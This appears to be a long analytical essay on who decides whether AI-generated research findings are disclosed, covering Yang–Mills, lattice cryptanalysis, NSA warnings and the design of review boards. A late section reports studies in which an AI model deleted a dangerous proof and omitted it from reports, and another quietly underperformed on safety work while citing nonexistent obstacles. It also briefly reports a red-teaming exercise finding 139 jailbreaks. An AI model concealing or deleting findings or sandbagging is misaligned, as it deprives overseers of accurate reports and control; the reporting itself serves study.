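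Woit argued that the secrecy therefore shielded the claim from the people best able to challenge it. One of his examples concerns what it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist. Jaffe and Witten wrote the official statement of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. One of them was on the committee, and the other was on the advisory group that wanted immediate release. Woit quoted a passage in which they exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other methods establish the properties of the resulting theory.

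A proof of this kind starts with a sequence of approximations and shows that some selection of them approaches a limit. But different selections may approach different limits. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, the even-numbered terms approach 1 and the odd-numbered terms approach 0. A compactness argument alone may also establish little about the limiting theory. Woit concluded that OpenAI's proof was of this excluded kind and did not solve even the existence half of the problem. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that a paper accompanying the code acknowledges that it does not prove the limit is unique.

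Other specialists were more favourable than Woit. The committee judged that the proof did meet the existence requirement, and Witten called it a "very important milestone" in an interview with Mint. Woit may be wrong about how much the proof achieves, but for the first 15 days after the announcement, outsiders could not examine the code or the manuscript to debate this.

Woit's other example is more damaging. When the manuscript appeared, he found that the supposed completion of the Standard Model had no Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass in the accepted theory, and he considered OpenAI's description badly misleading. Woit is a hostile critic who dismissed much of the material as worthless, but any physicist with the manuscript can check whether it includes a Higgs field. Physicists could have raised this objection in October if they had been able to read the manuscript,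 but for a month they had only suspicions about OpenAI's description.

Woit also suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity before selling shares to the public. He reported no evidence that the physicists shared this aim. But a company can benefit from an unchallenged claim even if its reviewers act in good faith, which is a reason to judge the arrangement by its effects as well as their motives.

Doubt about a mathematical proof is a much weaker reason for secrecy than danger. If OpenAI had published a flawed proof of Yang–Mills existence, readers could have found the mistake and the company could have withdrawn the proof. The harm would have been wasted time and some embarrassment. Judge Warren's argument in the *Progressive* case, that publication might lead to an irreversible disaster, does not apply. Reviewers can also label a doubtful result as unchecked, as the computer scientists did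 in effect, and outsiders can then help check it.

The committee's position would have been stronger if OpenAI had kept quiet until the check was complete. The company had already done so for the 47 days between the first proof and the announcement, when the public had no claim to believe. But other people were working on the same problem. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and Ethan Sussman had been posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory, and they said they had an existence proof running to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. The longer OpenAI kept both its claim and its proof secret, the more effort they might have spent on a result it already had.

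## AI-found weaknesses in encryption and the cryptographers' review group

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models found an improved attack on HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a piece of software and that nobody has altered it. HAWK is an example of post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Today's quantum computers are too small to threaten encryption, but a large enough one could break most of the methods that now protect the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the American government, was considering HAWK as a future standard.

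Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Anthropic also described an attack on a weakened research version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. Anthropic said that neither result required changes to systems in use.

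Publishing the HAWK attack was an easy decision. The scheme was still experimental, so the attack put no working system at risk, and keeping it secret might have let NIST adopt a weak standard. The decision is much harder when a model finds a weakness in a method that banks and hospitals already use.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers customarily handle software flaws through a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to users, and the finder then publishes the details. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software that runs the Bitcoin network. Coin Insider reports that the developers released a fix before anyone described the bug publicly.

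Under this custom, finders keep a flaw secret to protect users until they have the repair. Finders often set a deadline for disclosure as well, so that a slow maker cannot keep the flaw secret forever.

The procedure works less well for encryption. A flaw in one company's program needs one repair, but thousands of products may use the same encryption method, and warning all their makers would in effect make the flaw public. Replacing a method also takes years. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

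A new encryption method also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If a company keeps a practical attack secret, people go on using the weak method, and everything they send becomes readable once the attack gets out. But publishing the attack lets anyone with a store of old messages start reading them. A possible compromise is to tell people to change methods without saying why.

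### Two weeks of rumour

Anthropic's next finding concerned lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of stacked boxes, but cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. Some problems on these lattices, such as finding the point nearest to a given spot, seem too hard even for a quantum computer. NIST therefore based two of its post-quantum standards on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

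On 16 November Anthropic privately shared its findings with several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Other researchers learned of them after a mid-November workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough.

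The next day Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) includes his post and a Reuters report that Anthropic was planning an announcement.

Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The site listed 21 leading researchers and promised a statement soon. By midday more than 1.9 million people had seen the post, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, and some concluded that Anthropic was about to announce a major break in encryption. Weis replied that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement.

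Anthropic published four papers the following evening. The review group released its assessment the same day.

### What the papers do and do not threaten

One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, which means that its cost grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. An algorithm can have this property and still be useless at the sizes people actually use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method takes $2^n$ steps on a problem of size $n$, while a new one takes $2^{500} \times 2^{n/2}$. The new method is faster only if

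$$2^{500 + n/2} < 2^n, \quad \text{that is, if } n > 1000$$

At $n = 300$, the old method takes $2^{300}$ steps and the new one takes $2^{650}$, so the old method would be far faster for an attacker.

Anthropic's algorithm has the same drawback. The Tech Portal reports that the review group estimated that breaking today's encryption with it would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits. Independent researchers told NPR that the quantum computer needed would contain more atoms than the observable universe.

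The algorithm exploits the extra mathematical regularity of structured lattices, which designers chose because they make encryption more efficient. Anthropic said its other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack this regularity.

| Method | Effect of the four papers |
|---|---|
| RSA and elliptic-curve methods, used across the internet | None, although a large quantum computer could break them by older methods |
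| Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures | None |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA (structured lattices) | No practical attack, but less long-term confidence |
| Unstructured lattices | More confidence |

The review group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. It pointed out that delaying would leave them relying on older methods that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace one method quickly.

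Experts disagreed about how worrying the result is in the long run. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, told NPR that people should "absolutely not" panic, while Aaronson feared that later discoveries would make the weakness usable. The answer depends mainly on whether the algorithm's huge constant, the counterpart of $2^{500}$ in the example, can be reduced. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, called the algorithm "impractical, even galactic" but added that "history points to large constants melting", as The Block reports. The review group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements. That prospect is a good reason to prepare alternatives, but it was not a reason to stop using the new standards in November.

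### A group that can only advise

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and prepare for future breaks. It cannot order a company to publish or to wait, and NIST can ignore its recommendations. This makes it more like the mathematicians' advisory group than the five physicists to whom OpenAI gave control of a manuscript. A body with so little power needs little formal authority, but its opinion can still be very influential. Knodel calls the group's assessment the important part of the story and urges journalists and policymakers to consult independent cryptographers.

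It is unclear who chose the 21 members or how they will decide which findings to review. NPR reports that many of them had attended the MIT workshop, and The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had shared its findings with several of them beforehand. Anthropic had therefore chosen to tell at least some of the people who judged its work in public. Any company wanting an honest check would have approached leading lattice experts, of whom there are few, so this does not show that they were biased. But a researcher who hopes to see the next finding early has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

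The members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Ryan Williams of MIT, who also helped organise the review of OpenAI's result on 3-SAT. Others have ties to the cryptocurrency business, according to The Block. Justin Thaler is a research partner at the venture capital firm a16z, and Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, which runs a cryptocurrency network. Serving in a personal capacity does not remove these interests, and a statement that a signature method is unsafe could lower the price of every currency that uses it.

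The group has an advantage over the 1980 study group, which the NSA had requested and whose members included the agency's general counsel. In its assessment, the group also did more than repeat Anthropic's reassurance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it called on AI laboratories to disclose new findings responsibly and asked NIST to prioritize standards with more varied designs.

Publishing the papers on the same day as the assessment was the best safeguard, because any cryptographer who distrusted the group could check its conclusions against the evidence. Nobody could do this with OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim in October.

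### Whether the alarm was avoidable

Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had obtained a draft, posted on 30 November that he did not think the result affected major cryptocurrencies. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. The Tech Portal reports that other experts complained to CNN about undue panic online and in boardrooms.

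Some of this alarm came from sources other than Anthropic. The Block describes cryptocurrency projects reacting during the previous week to AI's general progress in mathematics, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On 24 November the Ethereum Foundation doubled the team that protects its network. Knodel blames breathless commentary and thinks people should have waited for the papers. She also finds the review group's launch ironic, because the group was meant to calm such situations but its website made this one worse.

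Asking people to wait is reasonable if they know what they are waiting for. In late November, people who ran banks or held cryptocurrency had heard that someone might have broken their encryption, but they did not know which method or when they would find out. Enough people had seen the findings for rumours to spread, but few of them would say anything specific.

There was still a good case for telling some experts first. The AES attack in July had taken two researchers nearly a month to check. If Anthropic had published a mistaken attack on ML-KEM, organisations might have abandoned a sound method or put off replacing an old one. Advance notice also meant an independent assessment was ready when the papers came out. If the experts had found that the attack worked in practice, they and the government could have started preparing a response before criminals had the details.

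This last reason no longer applied once the experts agreed that the attack was impractical. Anthropic could then have announced that it would publish a theoretical result about lattices on 30 November and that no system in use was at risk. One possible objection is that naming lattices might have led others to look for the same weakness, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But a rival who found it a few days early would have gained an attack that no possible machine could run. A better objection is that reassurance might not have worked, since the rumours continued after Aaronson said that systems in use were safe. However, he was passing on a hint about someone else's work, and people would probably have given more weight to a statement from the company itself that included a publication date. Two weeks of private checking was reasonable, but Anthropic should have said something when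 the rumours reached the press on 26 November.

### Peikert's call for access and failed attacks

Peikert had proposed a broader remedy in an opinion article on 20 November, before the rumours became widespread. He asked AI laboratories to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. He argued that the lack of information on how well AI performs against widely used methods "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust", according to Coin Insider.

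Failed attacks are useful evidence because cryptographers trust a method largely on the strength of other people's failure to break it. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a method has a serious weakness, and that a particular model would find such a weakness half the time. If the model searches and finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.053$$

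or about 5 percent. If the laboratory does not publish the failure, everyone outside it should still believe 10 percent. A laboratory's silence about a method could also mean that it never looked, or that it found a weakness and is keeping it secret.

Anthropic partly met this request. It reported trying and failing to extend the lattice attack to widely used systems. According to Coin Insider, the company also found no improvement in attacks by conventional computers on mainstream lattice methods. But Anthropic used unreleased models, so outside cryptographers could not repeat the tests or try other approaches.

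Peikert's proposal carries some risk. A detailed account of a failed attack might contain an idea that a stronger model could complete, and a model that helps academics attack encryption could also help a criminal. A laboratory could reduce these risks by giving access only to known researchers, and by publishing which encryption methods its models had attacked and how much computing time they had used, but not the partial results. Vaikuntanathan supports using AI to attack cryptography because it is better to find weaknesses before adversaries do. This argument depends on whoever finds a weakness telling the people who rely on the encryption.

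### The government's unnamed discoveries

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the encryption now in use, Matishak and Martin report. It called these findings, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The agency told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, and published guidance it had filed the day before.

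The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Both statements can be true, because a threat may be significant even if it is years away or affects only some systems. But officials did not explain how the statements fit together, and Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that this caused confusion. The experts in his article saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

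Neither statement named the discoveries or the companies. A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a discovery other than Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, but would not say which companies had made the disclosures. Many readers had assumed that the NSA meant Anthropic's papers.

The NSA's guidance is consistent with this account. Matishak and Martin note that the agency left the lattice standards unchanged, which would be odd if it were worried about lattices. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods the government had never approved for these networks, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but it did not say anyone had broken them. It also suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems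 that cannot change yet. It probably would not have done so if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key size.

In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter offers two explanations for the NSA's push: either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve methods, or the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers after all. Such a discovery would be among the most important in the history of cryptography, whereas the lattice papers would pose no threat to anyone for the foreseeable future. Outsiders, including executives deciding how much to spend on new equipment, had no way to tell which explanation was closer to the truth.

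If the official was right, the companies and the government are withholding a discovery about encryption that people use now. They have the strongest reason for secrecy of any AI case so far, because publishing a practical attack could expose private data before anyone could change methods. They have also told people how to protect themselves, which doesn't require knowing how the attack works.

But the public has only their word for how serious the danger is. The joint statement describes its assessment as the government's own, made "in consultation with these technology companies", and the companies have a commercial interest in how the public sees their models. The government gave no date for publishing the discoveries and named no one outsiders could object to. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might prefer some weaknesses to stay unrepaired abroad, just as agencies have kept software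 flaws for their own use. There is no evidence that it is doing so here. CBS News also raises the risk that hackers could steal an attack from the company that found it, leaving users to face the attack without knowing what it was.

The review group could reduce this dependence on the government's word. Some of its members could examine the discoveries in confidence and report which systems are at risk and how soon, without describing the attack. They did much the same for the lattice papers, but Anthropic had chosen to give them access. The group has no power to demand access from the government or any other company.

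## Who should sit on such a body, and how it can be captured

The people who withheld findings in these cases ranged from individual physicists to a cabinet secretary. In 2007 the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out five arrangements for controlling biological research that could do harm as well as good, running from complete freedom for the individual scientist to complete control by the government.

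| Arrangement | Who decides | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the individual scientist | The researcher | Szilard holding back his reactor paper, Joliot-Curie publishing his neutron count |
| Institutional control | A university, laboratory or company | Columbia's physicists under Pegram, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Institutional and governmental control | The institution, under government rules or advice | The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, the American handling of the H5N1 papers |
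| Independent authority | A body outside both | IBBIS, in part |
| Governmental control | The state | Restricted Data, secrecy orders, the Dutch export licence |

Breit's subcommittee and the Asilomar meeting don't fit this scale well, because in both, scientists tried to govern their profession together. Institutional control also means something different when the institution is a company that hopes to sell the result.

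Under shared control, the government's share can vary widely. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a policy that the United States adopted in 2012 for government-funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Researchers had to write an acceptable plan for reducing the risk. If they could not, the funding agency could classify the research, stop funding it, or ask them to redact their papers voluntarily. The agency could therefore move a project most of the way towards full government control without a change in the law.

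Government control and decisions by individual scientists both have serious weaknesses. *The dual use of research ethics committees* warns that government control may threaten academic freedom, although it accepts that scientific freedom for its own sake may not outweigh preventing mass casualties. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines the view that scientists may make scientific decisions without morally appraising how people will use the knowledge. If a scientist who holds this view decides alone, nobody weighs the danger.

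An independent authority would avoid both problems, but none of the cases includes a fully independent one. IBBIS is outside government, but Microsoft endowed it, and an IBBIS staff member helped write the paper whose data it guards. The mathematicians' and cryptographers' groups are more independent, but they don't make any decisions. Even a fully independent authority could consist entirely of virologists or include none, so someone would still have to choose its members.

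### Experts

The argument for letting experts decide is that a finding's danger depends on what someone could do with it, and few people can judge that for a viral mutation or a lattice algorithm. Those who can't may release something dangerous or hold back anything that sounds alarming. The November rumours about encryption support this argument, since cryptographers who had read Anthropic's papers knew that no system was at risk, while many other people feared that some were.

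But the conclusion also depends on experts using their knowledge for everyone's benefit, and the people who understand a risky line of research best are often the people doing it. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) observe in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that scientists, like most special interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves. They accept that self-regulation may be practical for publications, but they want independent review of government-funded research by people with social and political as well as biological expertise.

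Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out a less obvious bias in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*: some people lack the skills to carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea. A panel of virologists who make viruses more transmissible would leave out every virologist who avoided that work because it seemed too dangerous.

Experts also have to weigh benefits against harms, which their training doesn't cover. The NSABB's criteria for this dated from 2007 (Imperiale, 2012), but its members still split over Fouchier's paper after seeing the same evidence.

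### Lay members and the Cambridge board

Virologists have no special authority on how much risk to accept for how much benefit, because that is a question of values. The people who would bear the risk, or go without the benefit, have a claim to help answer it. They should have seats if they can also learn enough of the technical facts. The best evidence that they can comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, though sceptics usually doubt that they can learn enough.

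In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the city council held two crowded hearings on whether it would be safe. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5 to 4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment, P3 and P4. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

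The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He told the council in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would try to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the issue had reached the council through scientists' disagreement about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views.

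The Harvard Crimson reported that he named nine "laymen", including a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, and a public health nurse. Another was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and the first chair was the city's health commissioner. The members were "lay" in the sense that they had no part in the research, though some of them knew a good deal of medicine.

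Sullivan asked the board to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health. Its members were to study the national guidelines, containment methods, checks on laboratories' compliance, and plans for accidents such as fires. They could request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, ask for laboratory designs, and take questions from residents. The board took longer than the two months it was given.

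The board recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the national guidelines, with extra conditions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald thought it had "exercised sober judgement". The council ratified the recommendations in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). That December, three former board members were advising the citizens' committee that now oversaw the research (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

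The praise from both sides is good evidence that the members understood the dispute, but weaker evidence that they judged the risk correctly, because the absence of accidents would also have supported a more permissive verdict. They also started from guidelines that scientists had helped to shape. But the National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge required university safety committees to include members representing laboratory technicians, and required safety training for the people doing the work. Asilomar's organisers had neglected these matters.

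The Cambridge case offers less reassurance about a body that works in secret. Lay members depend on experts for the facts, so whoever briefs them can steer them. In Cambridge, the scientists argued in public, and the board could hear each side attack the other's claims. On a company's release board, the only people who understand a finding may be employees who want to withhold it. Lay members would then need their own expert, with access to the finding, to argue for release.

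### Members from other countries

If the residents of Cambridge had a claim to judge the nearby laboratory, people everywhere have a similar claim to judge a finding about a virus that could reach them. A national board gives people in other countries no voice. It also can't protect its own citizens by itself because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, when every nation follows its own law, the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. An international body could represent the people at risk and stop one country from deciding for the rest.

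Adding members raises the risk that someone will leak the finding or that a member government will use it. Suppose each member state has a 2 percent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. With five members, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent a year, and with twenty it is about 33 percent. The risk of a leak matters most for a finding like the list of mutations, which would fit in a text message.

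The other danger is deadlock. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes by the Soviet Union, the United States, Russia and China. Some served national interests, but others may have reflected honest disagreement about the common good. Smith and Kamradt-Scott conclude that the international community is ill-equipped to govern the life sciences and that Australia should rely on national oversight.

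Twenty governments could get most of the benefit of representation without reading each finding. They could agree on the standard, choose the members of a small panel drawn from several countries, and see how many findings it withholds. The panel would decide individual cases by vote. Indonesia and Vietnam would still have to trust it with research on viruses from their patients, but they would have helped choose its members, which they could not do with the NSABB. Bostrom and colleagues raise one reason to exclude a country, which is that it might want a vote but intend to ignore the result if it lost.

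### How the voting rule changes the errors

Suppose five judges are considering a finding that should stay secret, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking that publication would do more good than harm. If any one of them can publish it alone, the chance of a wrongful release is

$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

where $p$ is each judge's chance of error and $N$ is the number of judges. Bostrom and colleagues call this effect the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require anyone to be reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic judge decides for everybody, and the more judges there are, the more optimistic that judge is likely to be. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's team was in this position, since it could publish whatever Columbia did.

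A veto reverses the problem. If the finding should be public but any one of the five can block it, the chance of wrongful withholding is also 41 percent. Under majority rule, at least three of the judges have to be wrong at once:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9 percent, whichever way they err. The table also includes a rule that requires four votes for release.

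| Rule for releasing a finding | Wrongful release | Wrongful withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Each percentage applies only to findings where that mistake is possible. Requiring four votes for release may be worth the extra wrongful withholding when a wrongful release could cause a catastrophe, but it would be absurd for a mathematical proof whose only problem is that nobody has checked it. The NSABB's 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's paper would have failed under a four-fifths rule.

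Sometimes the judges cannot vote because they don't know about one another, as when several companies' models make the same discovery. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each judge should then require a higher estimated value before acting. In their model, the true value of acting and the error in each judge's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1, and the value is as likely to be negative as positive. A single judge should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two judges should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

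They also consider an objection to this deference. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers. They reply that people may remember unilateral acts more when they went well than when they went badly, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have favoured the leak. The second reply weakens their case, because it makes the result depend on who counts as a voter. If everyone with access works for the same government, a majority of them may mostly reflect what that government wants.

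The figure of 0.9 percent also depends on the judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose all five trained in the same field and share a blind spot that misleads them in 5 percent of cases. In the remaining cases they err independently, and each judge is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.1 percent of the time, almost six times as often as before, and adding more judges with the same training cannot bring this below 5 percent. If the judges shared all their errors, the majority would be wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single judge.

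A shared employer can have the same effect. Five virologists with different training may still all own shares in the company, or all expect it to blame them if a release goes wrong. Replacing one of them with an outsider would add a fresh view, but it would take three outsiders to outvote the rest.

### Appointment, dismissal, money and the agenda

A body is captured when someone uses its powers for the benefit of a state, a firm or a profession instead of the public. The easiest way to do this is to appoint people who already agree, because nobody then has to instruct them and each member can truthfully say they voted as they thought right. Sullivan picked the whole Cambridge board, and OpenAI picked the physicist who recruited the rest of his committee. The 1981 cryptography scheme guarded against this better, since the NSA's director chose only two of the five reviewers.

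Whoever can dismiss members can undo a careful appointment process. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and chose replacements. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would make this harder. But a government can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty, and the NSABB recently had only five voting members out of a possible 25.

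Control over a body's money is a more routine way to influence it. The Cambridge board needed the city manager's approval to hire scientific consultants, so he could have decided whose advice it heard, though there is no sign that he abused this power. Even an endowment, like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS, can still leave a body's members grateful to the donor or hoping for another gift.

A government can also influence a company's decisions without changing its board. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that the government had asked it to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and the company began with a small group of trusted partners. The newsletter adds that Anthropic had reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic's executives might reasonably want to avoid another order like the one the Commerce Department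 issued on 12 June, which would make the department's requests hard to refuse.

The least visible way to capture such a body is to control which cases reach it, because the body leaves no vote or dissent to examine on a case it never receives. In 2012 the NIH set the NSABB's agenda, and the Patent Office still selects which private applications the defence agencies see.

This seems to have happened to a government study of AI systems. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI, ran an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break the safeguards of several systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model would give information about joining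 terrorist groups if a user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had been very difficult to release such studies even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

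These accounts are mostly anonymous, and the sources disagree about which part of the report was politically awkward. Caution was also reasonable, since a list of 139 working methods would help people misuse the systems. But nobody has reported that officials gave this reason, and they could have published a summary without the methods. In July 2025 the administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing. If the sources are right, officials withheld a publicly funded finding to spare their agency a political dispute, and no board considered whether the public should have it.

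### Findings that a model leaves out

A human screener who withholds a finding knows about it and could testify later. But when an AI system does the research, it may determine which findings people hear about. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested this in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* by giving four models the role of an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that no human could make the discovery in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. The researchers also told it that such reports often leaked to the military. Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics. In each field the researchers tried eight main findings, five of which had both good and harmful uses. One was a fast way to factor large numbers,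 which would break much of today's encryption. The researchers never described any finding as dangerous in the prompt.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports. In 57 percent of the episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. In one mathematics episode it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding and always reported the deletion when they did.

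These figures come from an invented scenario in which the models had discovered nothing and had a strong hint that their readers could not keep a secret, so GPT-5.6 might omit far less in ordinary use. The results are also new, and other researchers rarely check work of this kind. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers from the field and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, though the sample was small and he coded it by himself.

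Astra's better performance may not carry over to other tasks either. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI tested the model after complaints in late August that it was quietly doing worse work on AI safety research. Astra completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety scenarios and 16 percent in those testing basic capabilities. It had dropped workable approaches and cited obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. Its engineers suspected that training had accidentally rewarded concealed refusals, and they found a grading tool that scored concealed refusals above open ones. A company can therefore shape what its model withholds without intending to.

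A model that omits findings has the same effect as a single judge with a veto who acts before the board meets. Suppose a model wrongly drops 10 percent of the findings that should be public, and the five independent judges then vote by majority on the rest. The public wrongly loses

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.108$$

or nearly 11 percent of them, and almost all of that loss happens before anyone votes. Better judges would hardly change the total. The same arithmetic applies to a software filter or an official who sets the agenda, but they usually leave the original file in place. If the model has deleted the only copy, as in the factoring episode, a board cannot reconsider. The company could prevent this by copying the model's work to storage that the model cannot alter, and by having someone outside the project compare a sample of the files with the reports.

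## Appeals and expiry dates

People can appeal only against decisions they know about. Most of the people who fought secrecy in the earlier cases already had the finding. Davida knew how his encryption device worked, and Fouchier had written the paper on bird flu. Patients who need a withheld treatment don't know that there is anything to ask for. An expiry date, or sunset, can help them because it doesn't depend on anyone objecting. Unless someone justifies renewing the restriction, it lapses on that date and the finding becomes public, even if no outsider has heard of it.

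### A public policy about secret findings

Democracy requires officials to act in public, but some policies that voters want would fail if everyone knew the details. *Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), argues that a policy of keeping something secret can itself be public. Voters can decide whether the police should use unmarked cars, for example, without knowing which cars they are. Similarly, a legislature could debate what kinds of findings an AI company may withhold, who decides and for how long, without seeing any of the findings.

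Kant proposed a weaker test, which an action passes if the principle behind it could be made public without defeating its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test may allow actual secrecy, since it applies to the principle and not to the action itself. A company's release board could apply the test in private and always find that it had passed. Thompson's requirement is better because outsiders can read the policy and object to it.

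Outsiders still can't tell whether the board follows its policy in a particular case. Someone has to see the secrets to check, and Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that this only moves the problem to whoever checks. Judges often lack the expertise to second-guess officials. Legislators who receive secret briefings must keep the secrets too, so voters can't tell whether they are questioning the officials or protecting them. Sagar concludes that the public depends in the end on leaks to the press, although leakers are also unaccountable and may have motives of their own.

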